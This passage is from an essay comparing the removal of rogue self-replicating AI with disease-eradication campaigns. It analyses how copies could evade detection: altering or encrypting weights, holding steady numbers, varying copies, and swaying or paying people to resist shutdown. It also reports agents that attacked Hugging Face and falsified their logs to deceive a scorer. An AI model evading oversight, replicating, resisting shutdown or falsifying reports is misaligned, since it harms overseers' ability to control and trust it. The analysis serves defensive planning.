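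Running copies must draw power, however. An H100 processor uses up to about 700 watts, so the larger model in Palisade's replication experiments, which needed two of them, would draw about 1.4 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater. In a data centre that consumes 100 megawatts, that is about one part in 70,000, too little for anyone to notice on the electricity meter. Ten thousand copies would need 14 megawatts. The owner of a building would certainly notice if they all ran there, but if they were spread over thousands of sites, the extra power used at each might go unnoticed. A model split across household devices uses less power but must send data between the devices for every word it produces. That traffic could look odd to anyone monitoring the home network.

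Identical copies of a rogue model would also be easier to detect than a pathogen. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and different files practically never do. Once investigators had one copy of the model, they could send its hash to every cloud company, and each could check its disks for a match without knowing how the model behaves. A laboratory looking for poliovirus, by contrast, needs a sample from the right person or sewer, and the virus mutates as it spreads.

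The fingerprint matches only exact copies. Changing one of the billions of numbers in the weights would produce a completely different hash but leave the model's behaviour almost the same. Encrypting the file would also change the hash. Investigators could look for close matches instead, but they would need to read the file, and many disks belong to people who have not agreed to a search. A rogue program that never alters its files would be easier to find than an infection without symptoms, but one that expects a search could easily remove this advantage by altering or encrypting them.

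METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in 2024 that authorities could not practically locate rogue AI running on hidden clusters of computers. The authors disagreed about how large such a population could become, which matters for detection because a few hundred small clusters could escape notice far more easily than a population large enough to strain the supply of processors.

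Later work has made it more plausible that AI can spread, but has not tested whether anyone could find it. Air and colleagues also conclude that a replicating population would have no single off switch, but they add that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware, which would make them easier to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another danger, a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. Nobody would look for them, because the records would list them as gone. No full rogue replicator is known so far, so no one has had a real hidden population to search for.

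Famulare's polio model suggests that such a population might stay hidden longest by holding its size steady. In the model, the virus circulates longest without paralysing anyone when each infection leads to exactly one more on average. If each leads to more, the virus soon paralyses someone, and if each leads to fewer, it dies out. A virus reaches that balance by chance, but a program that plans could aim for it by making only enough copies to replace its losses. The growth rates in Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments would then be of little use in judging how visible the program was.

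### Twelve days in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence of how quickly people notice a large group of agents doing something they shouldn't. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from an OpenAI technical report.

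| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | An outage sets off a second alert. Staff find a serious compromise and take the affected system offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | The agents' new activity begins. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
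| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert about different activity. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion. |

OpenAI took 11 days to receive an alert that led it to the agents and 12 days to link them to the attack, which by then had been over for a week. These times are close to the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not know that its own agents were responsible.

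OpenAI had detected related activity much earlier. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and the June alert led investigators to the right test. The investigators did not recognise what they had found, probably because the agents had been assigned to hack, so signs of hacking looked like a normal part of the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also maintains that the safeguards on its public products, which were switched off for the test, would have flagged the behaviour.

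OpenAI did not stop the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified, and the agents still active had learned little that helped them with the test. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI shut down the test and then the models. By 23 July, staff reported that everything running on the main model's family was off. Six days later they found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut it down too.

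These were machines that OpenAI owned and could inspect at will. Finding the last copy that showed no sign of activity would presumably take longer on other people's computers. The agents were also not trying to stay hidden from people. Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents tampered with the records of their own actions, they wanted to deceive the test's automated scorer. Even so, about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

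### How many clean searches are enough

When a campaign stops finding its target, the people running it must decide whether the target is gone. Suppose that before the search begins there is a 50 per cent chance that a rogue copy survives, and that each search would find a surviving copy 30 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such campaigns, 500 would have a survivor and 500 would not. After ten searches, about 14 of the 500 surviving copies would still be undetected, because 0.7^10 is about 0.028. The 500 campaigns without a survivor would also have found nothing, so a copy would survive in about 14 of the 514 campaigns with ten clean searches, or about 3 per cent.

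If each search would find a survivor only 5 per cent of the time, ten searches miss it in about 299 of the 500 cases. Then 299 of 799 campaigns with clean records still have a survivor, or about 37 per cent. In general, if a search finds a survivor with probability p, the chance that one remains after n clean searches is

(1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n)

| Chance that one search finds a survivor | Chance of survival after 10 clean searches | Clean searches needed to bring it to 1% |
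|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 30% | 3% | 13 |
| 10% | 26% | 44 |
| 5% | 37% | 90 |
| 1% | 47% | 458 |

The remaining risk also depends on how likely a survivor was before the searches began. If that chance were 90 per cent, and each search had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a survivor, ten searches that found nothing would still leave a 20 per cent chance that one existed.

The formula multiplies the chances together, which is correct only if the searches are independent, meaning that a miss in one does not make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose that in 100 of the 500 campaigns with a survivor, the copy is somewhere the method cannot reach, such as an encrypted disk. Ten searches will find nearly all of the other 400 copies but none of these 100. The chance that a copy remains after ten clean searches is then about 18 per cent instead of 3, and more searches of the same kind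 cannot bring it below about 17 per cent.

Borno was such a case, because the same insecurity could defeat one search after another even though the virus planned nothing. Removal also makes later searches harder, since each sweep takes out the copies that are easiest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which are better at evading detection will outcompete the rest. A campaign that measured its 30 per cent on the copies it had already caught would therefore overestimate its chance of finding those that remained. A target that plans can also learn when searches happen, stop running until they are over, or falsify the records that the searchers rely on, and ten clean results might then be no better evidence than one.

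Searching in a different way helps more than repeating the same search. Polio programmes test sewage for virus, which infected people shed whether or not they are ill, so the tests can find it in a town where no children are paralysed. But sewage tests cover only fixed sites, and Famulare notes that there was no practical way to quantify what a negative sample meant. For software, measuring power use can detect a running copy whose file has been altered, and scanning disks can detect an unaltered copy that is not running. Neither method would detect an altered copy that is not running.

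## Stored copies, reservoirs and return after clearance

Removing a whole population from one area achieves little if others can return from elsewhere. Vaccination brought yellow fever cases in Nigeria down to zero in 1996, but the virus survived in monkeys, a reservoir from which mosquitoes can carry it to people. The American Society for Microbiology reports that vaccination rates then fell, and a new outbreak began in September 2017. Doctors had known about the monkey reservoir for decades, but the planners of the Guinea worm campaign had good reason to think the worm had no animal reservoir.

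### Guinea worm in dogs

People catch Guinea worm, a parasite, by drinking water that contains infected water fleas or by eating undercooked fish. About a year later the adult worm emerges through a painful blister, usually on a leg or foot. Patients often soak the blister for relief, and the worm then releases larvae into the water. No vaccine or drug exists, so health workers keep patients out of the water, hand out filters and treat ponds with a larvicide.

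According to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #322* (2025), a newsletter from the nonprofit that leads the campaign, scientists knew in 1980 that dogs could catch the worm in a laboratory, but natural infections were rare. Experience in Uzbekistan was also encouraging, because infections in dogs stopped after the Soviet Union eliminated the worm in people there in the 1930s. Since 2012, however, infected dogs have become the campaign's main difficulty. The table below takes its figures up to 2024 from *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, and its later figures from The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026) and *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026).

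| Year | Human cases | Infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | About 3.5 million | No figure |
| 2023 | 14 | 854 |
| 2024 | 15 | 664 |
| 2025 | 10 | 684, of which 622 were dogs |
| 2026, first months | 1 | 88 in Cameroon alone |

The campaign has almost eliminated human cases, but genetic tests on worms from the border between Chad and Cameroon show that people, dogs and cats share a single worm population, so the animals can keep reinfecting people. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore changed its definition of eradication in 2023 to require at least three years without an adult female worm in any person or animal worldwide.

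Cameroon had no Guinea worm cases for years after 1997, and WHO certified it free of the worm in 2007. Infected dogs then brought the worm back from Chad, and Cameroon detected it in 2019. Hopkins and colleagues say the worm became established again because the country responded slowly. In 2025 Cameroon had 445 of the world's 694 known infections, and in April 2026 WHO declared the worm endemic there again.

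A campaign can still succeed against a disease that has a reservoir if it can work inside that reservoir. Villagers in Cameroon now tie up their dogs and bury fish waste, and infections in the first four months of 2026 were 65 per cent lower than a year earlier. Wild animals are harder to manage. The only person known to have had the disease in early 2026, a 29-year-old man in Ethiopia, had often drunk from forest ponds that baboons also use. In Mali the obstacle is war, which kept health workers out of 24 per cent of the affected places in 2025.

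Angola may have had an undetected reservoir of Guinea worm. It found its first human case in 2018, in a girl with no known history of foreign travel, and geneticists have not linked Angola's worms directly to those of any other country.

### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she has no offspring. The United States released huge numbers of sterile males and had cleared its territory by 1966. It later worked with its neighbours to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap, a stretch of rainforest between Panama and Colombia, where sterile flies formed a barrier against the South American population. On Dowdle's scale this was elimination, although people usually call it eradication.

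The barrier failed in 2023. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reports that by October 2026 Mexico and Central America had recorded more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. The first U.S. case of the outbreak came on 3 June 2026. The country had 30 cases that month, 14 in July and 4 in August, and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, cited the decline as evidence that the response was working. Dave Taylor, an entomologist who had spent years on the government's screwworm programme, had warned in July against trusting low numbers. He noted in KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* that the United States had 473 cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the next year.

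By 6 November the total had reached 116 cases, 64 of them confirmed in the previous 30 days. USDA, the US agriculture department, had confirmed Arizona's first case on 28 October. The fly was still spreading at the end of November, and Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response.

In the 1960s and 1970s the United States released 500 million sterile flies a week, but the plants that bred them closed once the danger had passed. When the fly returned, the hemisphere's only plant was producing 100 million a week, and Rollins said the response needed 400 to 500 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico in June 2026. Taylor thought the programme's success had made it overconfident.

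A country that cleared rogue AI from its own computers while copies ran abroad would be in a similar position, but its border would be harder to defend. The campaigners could hold the fly at a narrow strip of land, whereas software can cross a border wherever data does, and a barrier would have to recognise it in encrypted traffic. A state that routes all its foreign traffic through a few gateways might manage a comparable barrier, but this would considerably burden everyone who uses the network.

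### Smallpox in freezers and in print

Smallpox has no animal host, so its only reservoirs are in laboratories. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from one in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer.

Laboratories began giving up their smallpox samples in 1977. By the end of 1983, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), only two centres held known stocks. One is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved its samples to VECTOR, a research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* cites a 2007 resolution that requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years. The latest visits listed in WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* were to VECTOR in November 2025 and to Atlanta in April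 and May 2026. The list shows no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, probably because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The known stocks of smallpox virus may not be the only ones. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the US National Institutes of Health campus found forgotten vials of the virus, apparently from the 1950s, and some of it was still alive.

The virus also survives as information, because researchers have published its genome. In an article quoted by The Scientist, Inger Damon of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two colleagues argued that published genomes and advances in synthetic biology make the final destruction of the virus "problematic". In 2018 Noyce, Lederman and Evans showed that horsepox, a related virus that seems to have disappeared from nature, could be recreated without a sample. They produced infectious virus from its published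 sequence, using manufactured DNA.

Destroying the stocks in Atlanta and Novosibirsk would therefore no longer guarantee extinction. But smallpox still reasonably counts as eradicated. Countries stopped vaccinating the general public decades ago, because guarding two stocks costs far less than vaccinating everyone, and a printed sequence can't infect anyone. A disease can count as eradicated even if a reservoir exists, as long as what remains there is inert and a few people can guard it.

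### Running processes and stored weights

A sample of smallpox is different from its genetic sequence, which only a skilled laboratory can turn into a virus. A weights file is like both the sample and the sequence, because it is ready to run and describes the model completely.

At least four things could count as the last copy of a rogue AI: a running process, a weights file, a set of instructions and memories that any capable model could act on, or the ability to build such a system again. Removing one can leave the others in place.

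A running process is the easiest form of the AI to remove once someone has found the machine, because cutting the power stops it and erases any unsaved working memory. But the files stay on the disk, and a program can be set up to restart when the power returns.

How much the weights matter depends on who has them. If a closed model's weights have never left its developer, the model has no outside reservoir, even if it has done damage elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its models. A single stolen copy of the weights would change this, because the thief could store it on an offline disk.

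Deleting every rogue copy of an open-weight model still leaves the copies that people downloaded lawfully. A hospital that uses the model to summarise records has done nothing wrong, and a campaign would need a very good reason to delete its files. It could instead ask owners to secure their copies, much as the Guinea worm campaign asks villagers to tie up their dogs rather than give them up. Such cooperation is rarely complete. In Chadian villages with recent dog infections, owners tied up 70 per cent of eligible dogs in 2024 and 45 per cent in the first half of 2025. Infections in Chad's animals still fell, because each dog kept out of the water reduces transmission, but one careless owner could be enough to restart a rogue AI population.

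An infected dog can contaminate a pond without anyone's help, but a file on a disk cannot start itself. Once no rogue process is left, the file will run again only if a person launches it or an ordinary program has an instruction to launch it later.

The risk then depends on how many copies there are and how likely each is to be misused. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10,000 owners keep a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of letting a rogue version loose, through malice or carelessness. The chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in ten years. Deleting nine-tenths of the copies would still leave a ten-year risk of about 10 per cent. With only two owners, the ten-year risk would be 0.02 per cent. This calculation treats the owners as independent, but if someone published an easy way to make the model spread, the risk from every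 copy would rise at once.

### Instructions that any capable model could carry out

An AI agent also consists of text, including its instructions and notes on what it has done and learned. Some AI safety writers distinguish personality self-replicators, which spread by copying this text, from agents that copy their weights. A personality self-replicator doesn't need powerful processors of its own, because it can buy or steal access to a model on a company's computers, send the text there and act on the replies.

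Notes of 100,000 words take up about 600 kilobytes. A home connection that needs 13 hours to upload the larger model from Palisade's experiments could send them in a quarter of a second. Notes can also pass on real ability, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, where small models left notes for later copies.

How hard such an agent is to remove depends on which models it can use. If only a few companies offer models that are good enough, they can close its accounts or retrain their models to refuse its instructions. Retraining would be like vaccinating every possible host at once, which no health campaign has been able to do. But no single provider could stop an agent that moves from one company to another or falls back on a downloaded model, since providers can't retrain copies stored on other people's disks.

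Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, have spread from machine to machine in tests. This weakens one earlier reason not to worry, which was that open-weight models were too bad at long tasks to be a useful fallback. But the targets were unusually easy, and neither model had to survive for months while people tried to remove it.

People who distinguish personalities from models do not expect the distinction to last. Once an agent can reliably steal its own weights or run on open ones, it usually does better to copy the model too, because then no provider can cut it off. Pure personalities might persist where computing power is too scarce for a whole model. But many might die out, as most lineages in nature do, if providers notice them or altered copies work badly.

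Text also makes it hard to define the target. Laboratories examined 731 worms from animals in the first half of 2025 and identified 663 as Guinea worm, so the campaign could ignore the rest. No such test exists for a personality. Its instructions could be completely reworded and still have the same effect, and two models might follow identical instructions differently. After enough rewriting, people could reasonably disagree about whether the original agent still existed.

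### When eradication is well defined for software

If every process, weights file and set of notes were gone, people would still know how to build a similar system, but that knowledge is not really a copy of the original. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it would produce different weights and probably somewhat different behaviour. The result would be closer to a new disease than to the return of an old one, whereas smallpox made from its published sequence would be smallpox. No campaign could remove the knowledge anyway, and if eradication required removing it, smallpox would not count as eradicated either.

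That leaves the processes, the files and the text. Eradication is well defined when investigators can tell which of these belong to the target, and attainable when whatever remains is guarded well enough that they can stop searching.

| Form of the rogue AI | What could restart it once every process has stopped | Best realistic result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model that never left its developer | The developer's own copies | Eradication |
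| Closed model with stolen copies | Any stolen copy not yet found | Eradication, but hard to confirm |
| Open-weight model that someone retrained to spread | A hidden copy, or the same retraining on a lawful download | Eradication of that version, control of the danger |
| Instructions and memories that need a company's model | Saved text and one willing or careless provider | Elimination, one provider at a time |
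| Instructions and memories that run on open-weight models | Saved text and any suitable download | Control |

The table assumes that each system stays in the category where it is listed. But a closed model whose weights never left its developer could still leave instructions elsewhere for other models to follow, so investigators would have to look for those instructions as well as for weights.

Where only elimination or control is possible, the screwworm is a better guide than smallpox. The important decision is which defences to keep after the last known case. For rogue AI, these would include people who can recognise it, agreements that let providers act together, and the authority to shut machines down quickly. All of these would look wasteful after several years without a known case, as the plants that bred sterile screwworm flies did.

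## Resistance by mutation and resistance by planning

A target within a campaign's reach can still survive if the campaign's tools stop working, which can happen through selection, learning or planning. In selection, members that happen to carry some protection survive and leave more offspring than the rest. In learning, an individual that survives a trap, a poison or a hunter avoids it afterwards. In planning, the target prepares before it has suffered any harm.

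| Kind of resistance | What it requires | When it begins | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Some members with a protective difference | After the tool has killed many of the others | Mosquitoes and DDT |
| Learning | An individual that survives a first encounter | After that encounter | Rats and fast-acting poison |
| Planning | Knowledge of the campaigner's next step, or a good guess | Before the campaigner acts | No eradicated species |

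As far as anyone knows, smallpox and rinderpest did not even evolve resistance to their vaccines. The two worldwide eradications therefore involved unusually passive targets, and the failed campaigns are better evidence about resistance.

### DDT and chloroquine in the malaria programme

Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person. The worldwide malaria eradication programme of 1955 to 1969 relied mainly on spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. One spraying worked for six months to a year, whereas the earlier insecticide had to be applied every week, so for the first time teams could protect large rural areas.

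Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had already appeared in Greece in 1951. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that supporters of eradication took this as a reason to hurry, while DDT, the world's best weapon against malaria, still worked.

Resistance could spread within a few generations. Suppose that one mosquito in a million carries a protective mutation, and that in each generation spraying kills 90 per cent of the others and none of the carriers. If offspring have the same resistance as their parents, the ratio of carriers to the rest rises tenfold each generation, and after six generations carriers make up half the population. Real resistance usually spreads more slowly, because spraying misses many mosquitoes and inheritance is more complicated. But a tool that kills 90 per cent of a population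 at first may kill a far smaller share a year later.

A second tool that works differently greatly improves the odds of eradication. If one mosquito in a million can survive DDT and one in a million can survive some unrelated insecticide, only about one in a trillion can survive both. The malaria programme instead stopped draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first its planners thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary. Doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported in the late 1950s that the drug chloroquine was failing, and scientists confirmed resistance in 1960, but managers still expected spraying to eradicate the disease. By the mid-1960s researchers had also confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding contact with the insecticide, which meant they could survive without being resistant to it.

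Historians differ on how much resistance mattered. *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy With Short Notes on the Fight Against the Infection in the Mediterranean Basin* gives it great weight, while *The Global Health System* lists it alongside donor fatigue, local opposition and the difficulty of removing mosquitoes from many environments. Money was certainly a problem, because the United States, which had supplied more than 85 per cent of the World Health Organization's special malaria account, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the organisation's member states accepted control as the aim wherever eradication did not yet look feasible.

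Nájera and colleagues also blame the programme's rigidity. Its planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to, forbade local departures from the central plan, and preferred newly trained staff to experienced malariologists, who tended to adapt the plan to local conditions. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training, the surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures before the epidemic of 1968–69. The campaign hardly changed its plan in 14 years, which gave mosquitoes time to evolve resistance without any planning of their own.

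Selection acts on differences, so it can't favor one exact copy of a program over another. But a rogue AI's copies might still differ in their notes, their settings or the machines they run on.

### Rats that avoid what made them ill

Rats are cautious eaters. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a rat that finds an unfamiliar food sniffs it, takes a small sample and moves away. If the rat falls ill within several hours, it avoids that food in future. Rats that survive their first taste of a fast-acting poison therefore learn to refuse it.

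Pest managers get around rats' learned avoidance of poison by using poisons that act slowly. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* estimates that rats connect an illness with a food only if they fall ill within about six hours of eating it. Brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting, takes days to make a rat ill, so the rat keeps eating it. Learning can also help pest managers. In *Detection parameters for managing invasive rats in urban environments*, rats that had once touched or entered a monitoring device or a bait station with harmless bait were almost three times as likely to do so on later nights.

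Caution still delays eradication, especially when few rats remain. By one calculation, a rat needs one day to eat a lethal dose of either brodifacoum or a less potent poison, but if the bait is in an unfamiliar container, it needs two days for brodifacoum and 14 for the other poison. In a New Zealand experiment, researchers released a single Norway rat on a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares. It swam 400 metres to another island and evaded them for 18 weeks, until they used several detection and trapping methods at once.

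The six-hour limit is fixed in rats, so managers could design a poison around it. Investigators might try something similar with rogue software by watching the first copies they found without touching them, then shutting down every known copy at once so that none could warn the rest. This should work against a program that reacts only to harm. But a program that planned could assume from the start that someone was watching, and run its most visible copies only where losing them would matter little.

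Software would also lose less than rats do when passing on what it learned. Young rats pick up food preferences from adults, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether a rat can learn to avoid a poison from another rat's illness. Humans teach one another far more reliably, and a program can send its copies an exact record, much as the small models in Anthropic's study did with their notes.

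### A worm that chooses its own attacks

An ordinary worm can exploit only a fixed list of software flaws, so it can no longer spread once enough owners have installed patches, the updates that close those flaws. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto reported a worm without this limitation (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It uses a language model to examine each machine it meets, look for weaknesses, decide what to try, and change its approach when an attempt fails.

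The model was an unmodified open-weight release from 2025, small enough to run on one data-centre processor. The software around it supplied memory, tools and reference material, and let the copies share what they found. A copy on a machine too weak to run the model, such as a camera, could send its queries to a captured machine with a suitable processor.

The team released the worm into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines. Each machine had at least one known weakness, such as a published software flaw or a default password left in place. In each of 15 runs, the worm operated for seven days without human help. On average it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines (70 per cent) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 per cent). Copies produced further copies for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Press reports that the worm broke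 into nearly three-quarters of the network follow the paper's figure of 73.8 per cent, but that figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses, not of the 33 machines.

Patching one flaw does not stop such a worm, because it can look for another on the same machine and a different one on the next. Suppose a machine can have any of five flaws, and its owner has a 90 per cent chance of closing each. A worm that depends on one particular flaw can enter 10 per cent of such machines, while a worm that can use any of the five can enter 41 per cent, since the chance that all five are closed is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. Public warnings about new flaws can also help the worm. When the researchers gave it public information about flaws announced in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

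Only 44 per cent of attempts gave the worm full control of the machine, but other copies went back to the machines where earlier attempts had failed. They could also retake a machine that someone had cleaned, so a clean-up that didn't fix the weakness would have to be repeated. The worm's main limitation was its speed. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and Guan and colleagues put the time to reach half the network at about five days. At first the worm spread roughly linearly, at around three machines a day, which over time is much slower than the steady doubling that would most threaten a removal campaign.

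Several specialists doubted that the worm would do so well elsewhere. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that it was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The machines had no active defences, and he thought even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's activity. In Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026), security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that the worm has to move large model files across a network, which defenders can notice. He expects this to become harder to notice as models get smaller. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems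 are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off alarms.

Guan and colleagues concede most of this. Every machine in their network could reach every other, which they call a worst case, and dividing the network into sections would have held the worm back considerably. The main experiment also ran the model on a shared pool of processors, so the worm did not have to install it on captured machines. The researchers tested installation separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a hostile designer would probably add. The 62 per cent could therefore be too high or too low for a real network, since both the defences and the worm were weaker than they might be.

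For eradication, the larger gap is that nobody tried to remove the worm while it spread, so the results show a program planning its attacks but not planning against its own removal. Some copies came closest to resistance when they rewrote their own code after failed attempts, in some cases to get around security controls, without being told to change themselves. They were reacting to obstacles they had already met. This self-modification was also why the researchers placed their containment outside the machines the worm could control.

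### What it costs a copy to change

A wild population of mosquitoes varies enough that a few may survive almost any method used against them. Identical copies of a program have the same weaknesses, so a method that defeats one should defeat every other copy running in similar conditions. All the Toronto copies left similar traces in network traffic and logins, so a monitor set to recognise one could recognise the rest.

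The worm's copies also depended on the same few processors, since only five of the 33 machines represented computers with suitable ones. Guan and colleagues maintain that the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies can switch to other processors when defenders disable some machines. But if defenders cut off all five machines, along with any suitable processors outside the network, the copies on cameras and printers would be unable to reason.

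Investigators who captured one copy could run it in isolation thousands of times to learn how it responded to each measure they were considering. Nobody could rehearse the hunt for the last goat on Raoul Island this way.

A rogue AI that foresaw these dangers would have good reason to vary its copies, but the differences could make it harder for them to work together. The Toronto copies reserved targets to avoid duplicating work, passed on stolen passwords and lent one another computing power. All of this requires common formats and some trust. A copy that changed how it communicated might lose touch with the others, and one whose goals changed might compete with them for machines. Copies would also have to tell an altered copy from a decoy run by the campaign. If they used a shared secret key for this, the campaign might get the key by capturing one copy.

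Nobody seems to have measured how much change such cooperation can survive. The answer could matter a great deal if Crawley and Tanaka are right that cooperating agents have a population threshold below which they tend to shrink in number. The threshold in their main example is about 463 agents, so a population of 2,000 would be expected to grow. But if changes split it into five groups of 400 that no longer worked together, each group would be expected to shrink.

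Each change can also go wrong. If every rewrite has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a copy or exposing it, a copy that rewrites itself 20 times has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving undetected. A large population can survive such losses, as mosquito populations survive harmful mutations, but the last few copies can't, and they might do better to stay unchanged and hidden. The Toronto model was error-prone, with faulty attack code accounting for 66 per cent of its failed break-ins. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and a program, unlike a mosquito, can test a change before adopting it.

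The campaigner can also plan, and can use the same technology. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who did not work on the worm, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* that AI can repair the weaknesses it finds as well as attack them. Some companies have already tried to give defenders a head start. The Star reports that Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to about 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them, and that in June the company said it would add 150 more.

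Even with equal tools, defenders have to get repairs onto machines that belong to millions of different owners, while a rogue AI needs only some unrepaired machines. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs an AI security company, told Goldman that most organisations already have more vulnerabilities than they can realistically address. But defenders can work in the open, buy hardware instead of stealing it, and study captured copies of the AI for as long as they like.

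### When people defend the target

A target that plans may not need to defeat the campaign's tools if it can stop people from using them. A rogue AI could try to persuade the public that a shutdown was unnecessary or had a hidden purpose. It could pay someone with earned or stolen money to keep a copy running. It could make itself useful, perhaps by doing a small firm's accounts so well that the owner refused to switch it off. Nothing quite like this has happened in past eradication campaigns, but people have obstructed them for their own reasons, and the consequences give some idea of what a rogue AI might gain.

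In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, called for a halt to polio vaccination. He claimed to have evidence that the vaccine contained substances that cause infertility, and there were also rumours that it spread HIV. Five northern states suspended the vaccine according to *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013), or three according to *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007). Most resumed within a few months, but Kano took about a year.

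The rumours were false, but people had reasons for the distrust behind them. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American drug company Pfizer ran a trial on 200 children in Kano, giving half a new antibiotic and half a standard drug. Eleven died, five of them on the new drug. Families later sued, alleging that the company had not obtained informed consent, and Pfizer maintained that it had acted in the children's best interests. Ghinai and colleagues also describe a health service so neglected that only 4 per cent of children in northern Nigeria received all their routine vaccinations in 2003. Parents wondered why strangers came to the door with free polio drops when deadlier diseases went untreated. Kano's new governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, had political reasons to defy the federal government, and the war in Iraq had made many northern Muslims suspicious of anything from the West.

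Nigeria's polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. The virus spread from there to countries that had been free of it, as far away as Indonesia, and Jegede reports that the wider outbreak paralysed more than 1,500 children. The eradication campaign spent over $500 million responding to outbreaks. Vaccination coverage in the north was already poor before the boycott, so the boycott probably doesn't account for the whole rise, but a year's pause in vaccination in a few states set back the worldwide campaign.

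The Supreme Council rejected the federal government's laboratory results and then objected to the people the government had appointed to a second committee. The deadlock broke after state and religious representatives travelled to South Africa, Indonesia and India to watch the testing themselves, and Kano's delegates came back satisfied with an Indonesian supplier. David Heymann, a senior World Health Organization official, also bypassed the usual federal channels and dealt directly with Shekarau, who eventually had his own daughter vaccinated in public.

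A similar rumour had much less effect in Kenya in 2015, when Catholic bishops called for a boycott of polio vaccination. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the difference to northern Nigeria's history, including the Pfizer trial and a government policy from the 1980s that limited women to four children. False claims seem to do most harm where people already have grounds for distrust. The polio virus benefited from that distrust by luck, but a rogue AI could search for places where it exists and time its message to do the most damage. The effect might also outlast the campaign's first setback, since, according to *Implications of conflict on vaccination in the Sahel region*, the armed group Boko Haram has kept spreading the same rumours in northern Nigeria.

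As an unknown voice online, a rogue AI would lack the standing that boycott leaders such as Ahmed, Shekarau and the region's emirs had in their communities. It would probably have to work through people whom others already trusted, and any of them might expose it. Supporters might well change sides if they discovered where the message or the money came from.

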